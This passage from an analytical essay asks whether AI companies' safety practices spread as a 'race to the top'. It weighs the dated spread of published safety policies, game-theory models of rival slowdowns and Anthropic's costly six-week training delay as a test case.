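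The spread of written safety policies is better evidence, because anyone can check the dates. Anthropic published its policy for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also pushing for such policies, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so the later ones may owe more to politicians than to Anthropic's example. The same uncertainty applies to evaluators inside companies. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and Amodei notes that within weeks the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

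Policies that spread from one company to another can also get weaker, as all three companies' policies later did. Publishing a policy is easy, and companies seem to have copied the publishing more readily than the willingness to stop.

The models differ on whether rivals would follow a company that really slowed down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they would if its commitment is credible. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. With three companies, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less. The experiment gives some support to the idea that rivals would follow, because participants copied safe choices as well as unsafe ones. If companies behave the same way, one that wants to be copied would do best to act before its rivals make an unsafe move.

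Amodei admits to a difficulty with his strategy. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. If the race to the top worked mainly by making safety profitable, such sacrifices should be rare. They make more sense if a company must first adopt a safety practice at its own expense and can only hope that pressure from staff, customers or governments will later make its rivals do the same.

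Anthropic's six-week delay is a fairly clean test because it was public, costly and easy to copy, and no law required it. If OpenAI, Google or Meta delays a training run for similar reasons in the next few months, without an accident or a government order, that would be much stronger evidence for a race to the top than another published policy. If they instead use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic and its customers leave for the newer models, other companies will have good reason not to delay their own training runs.
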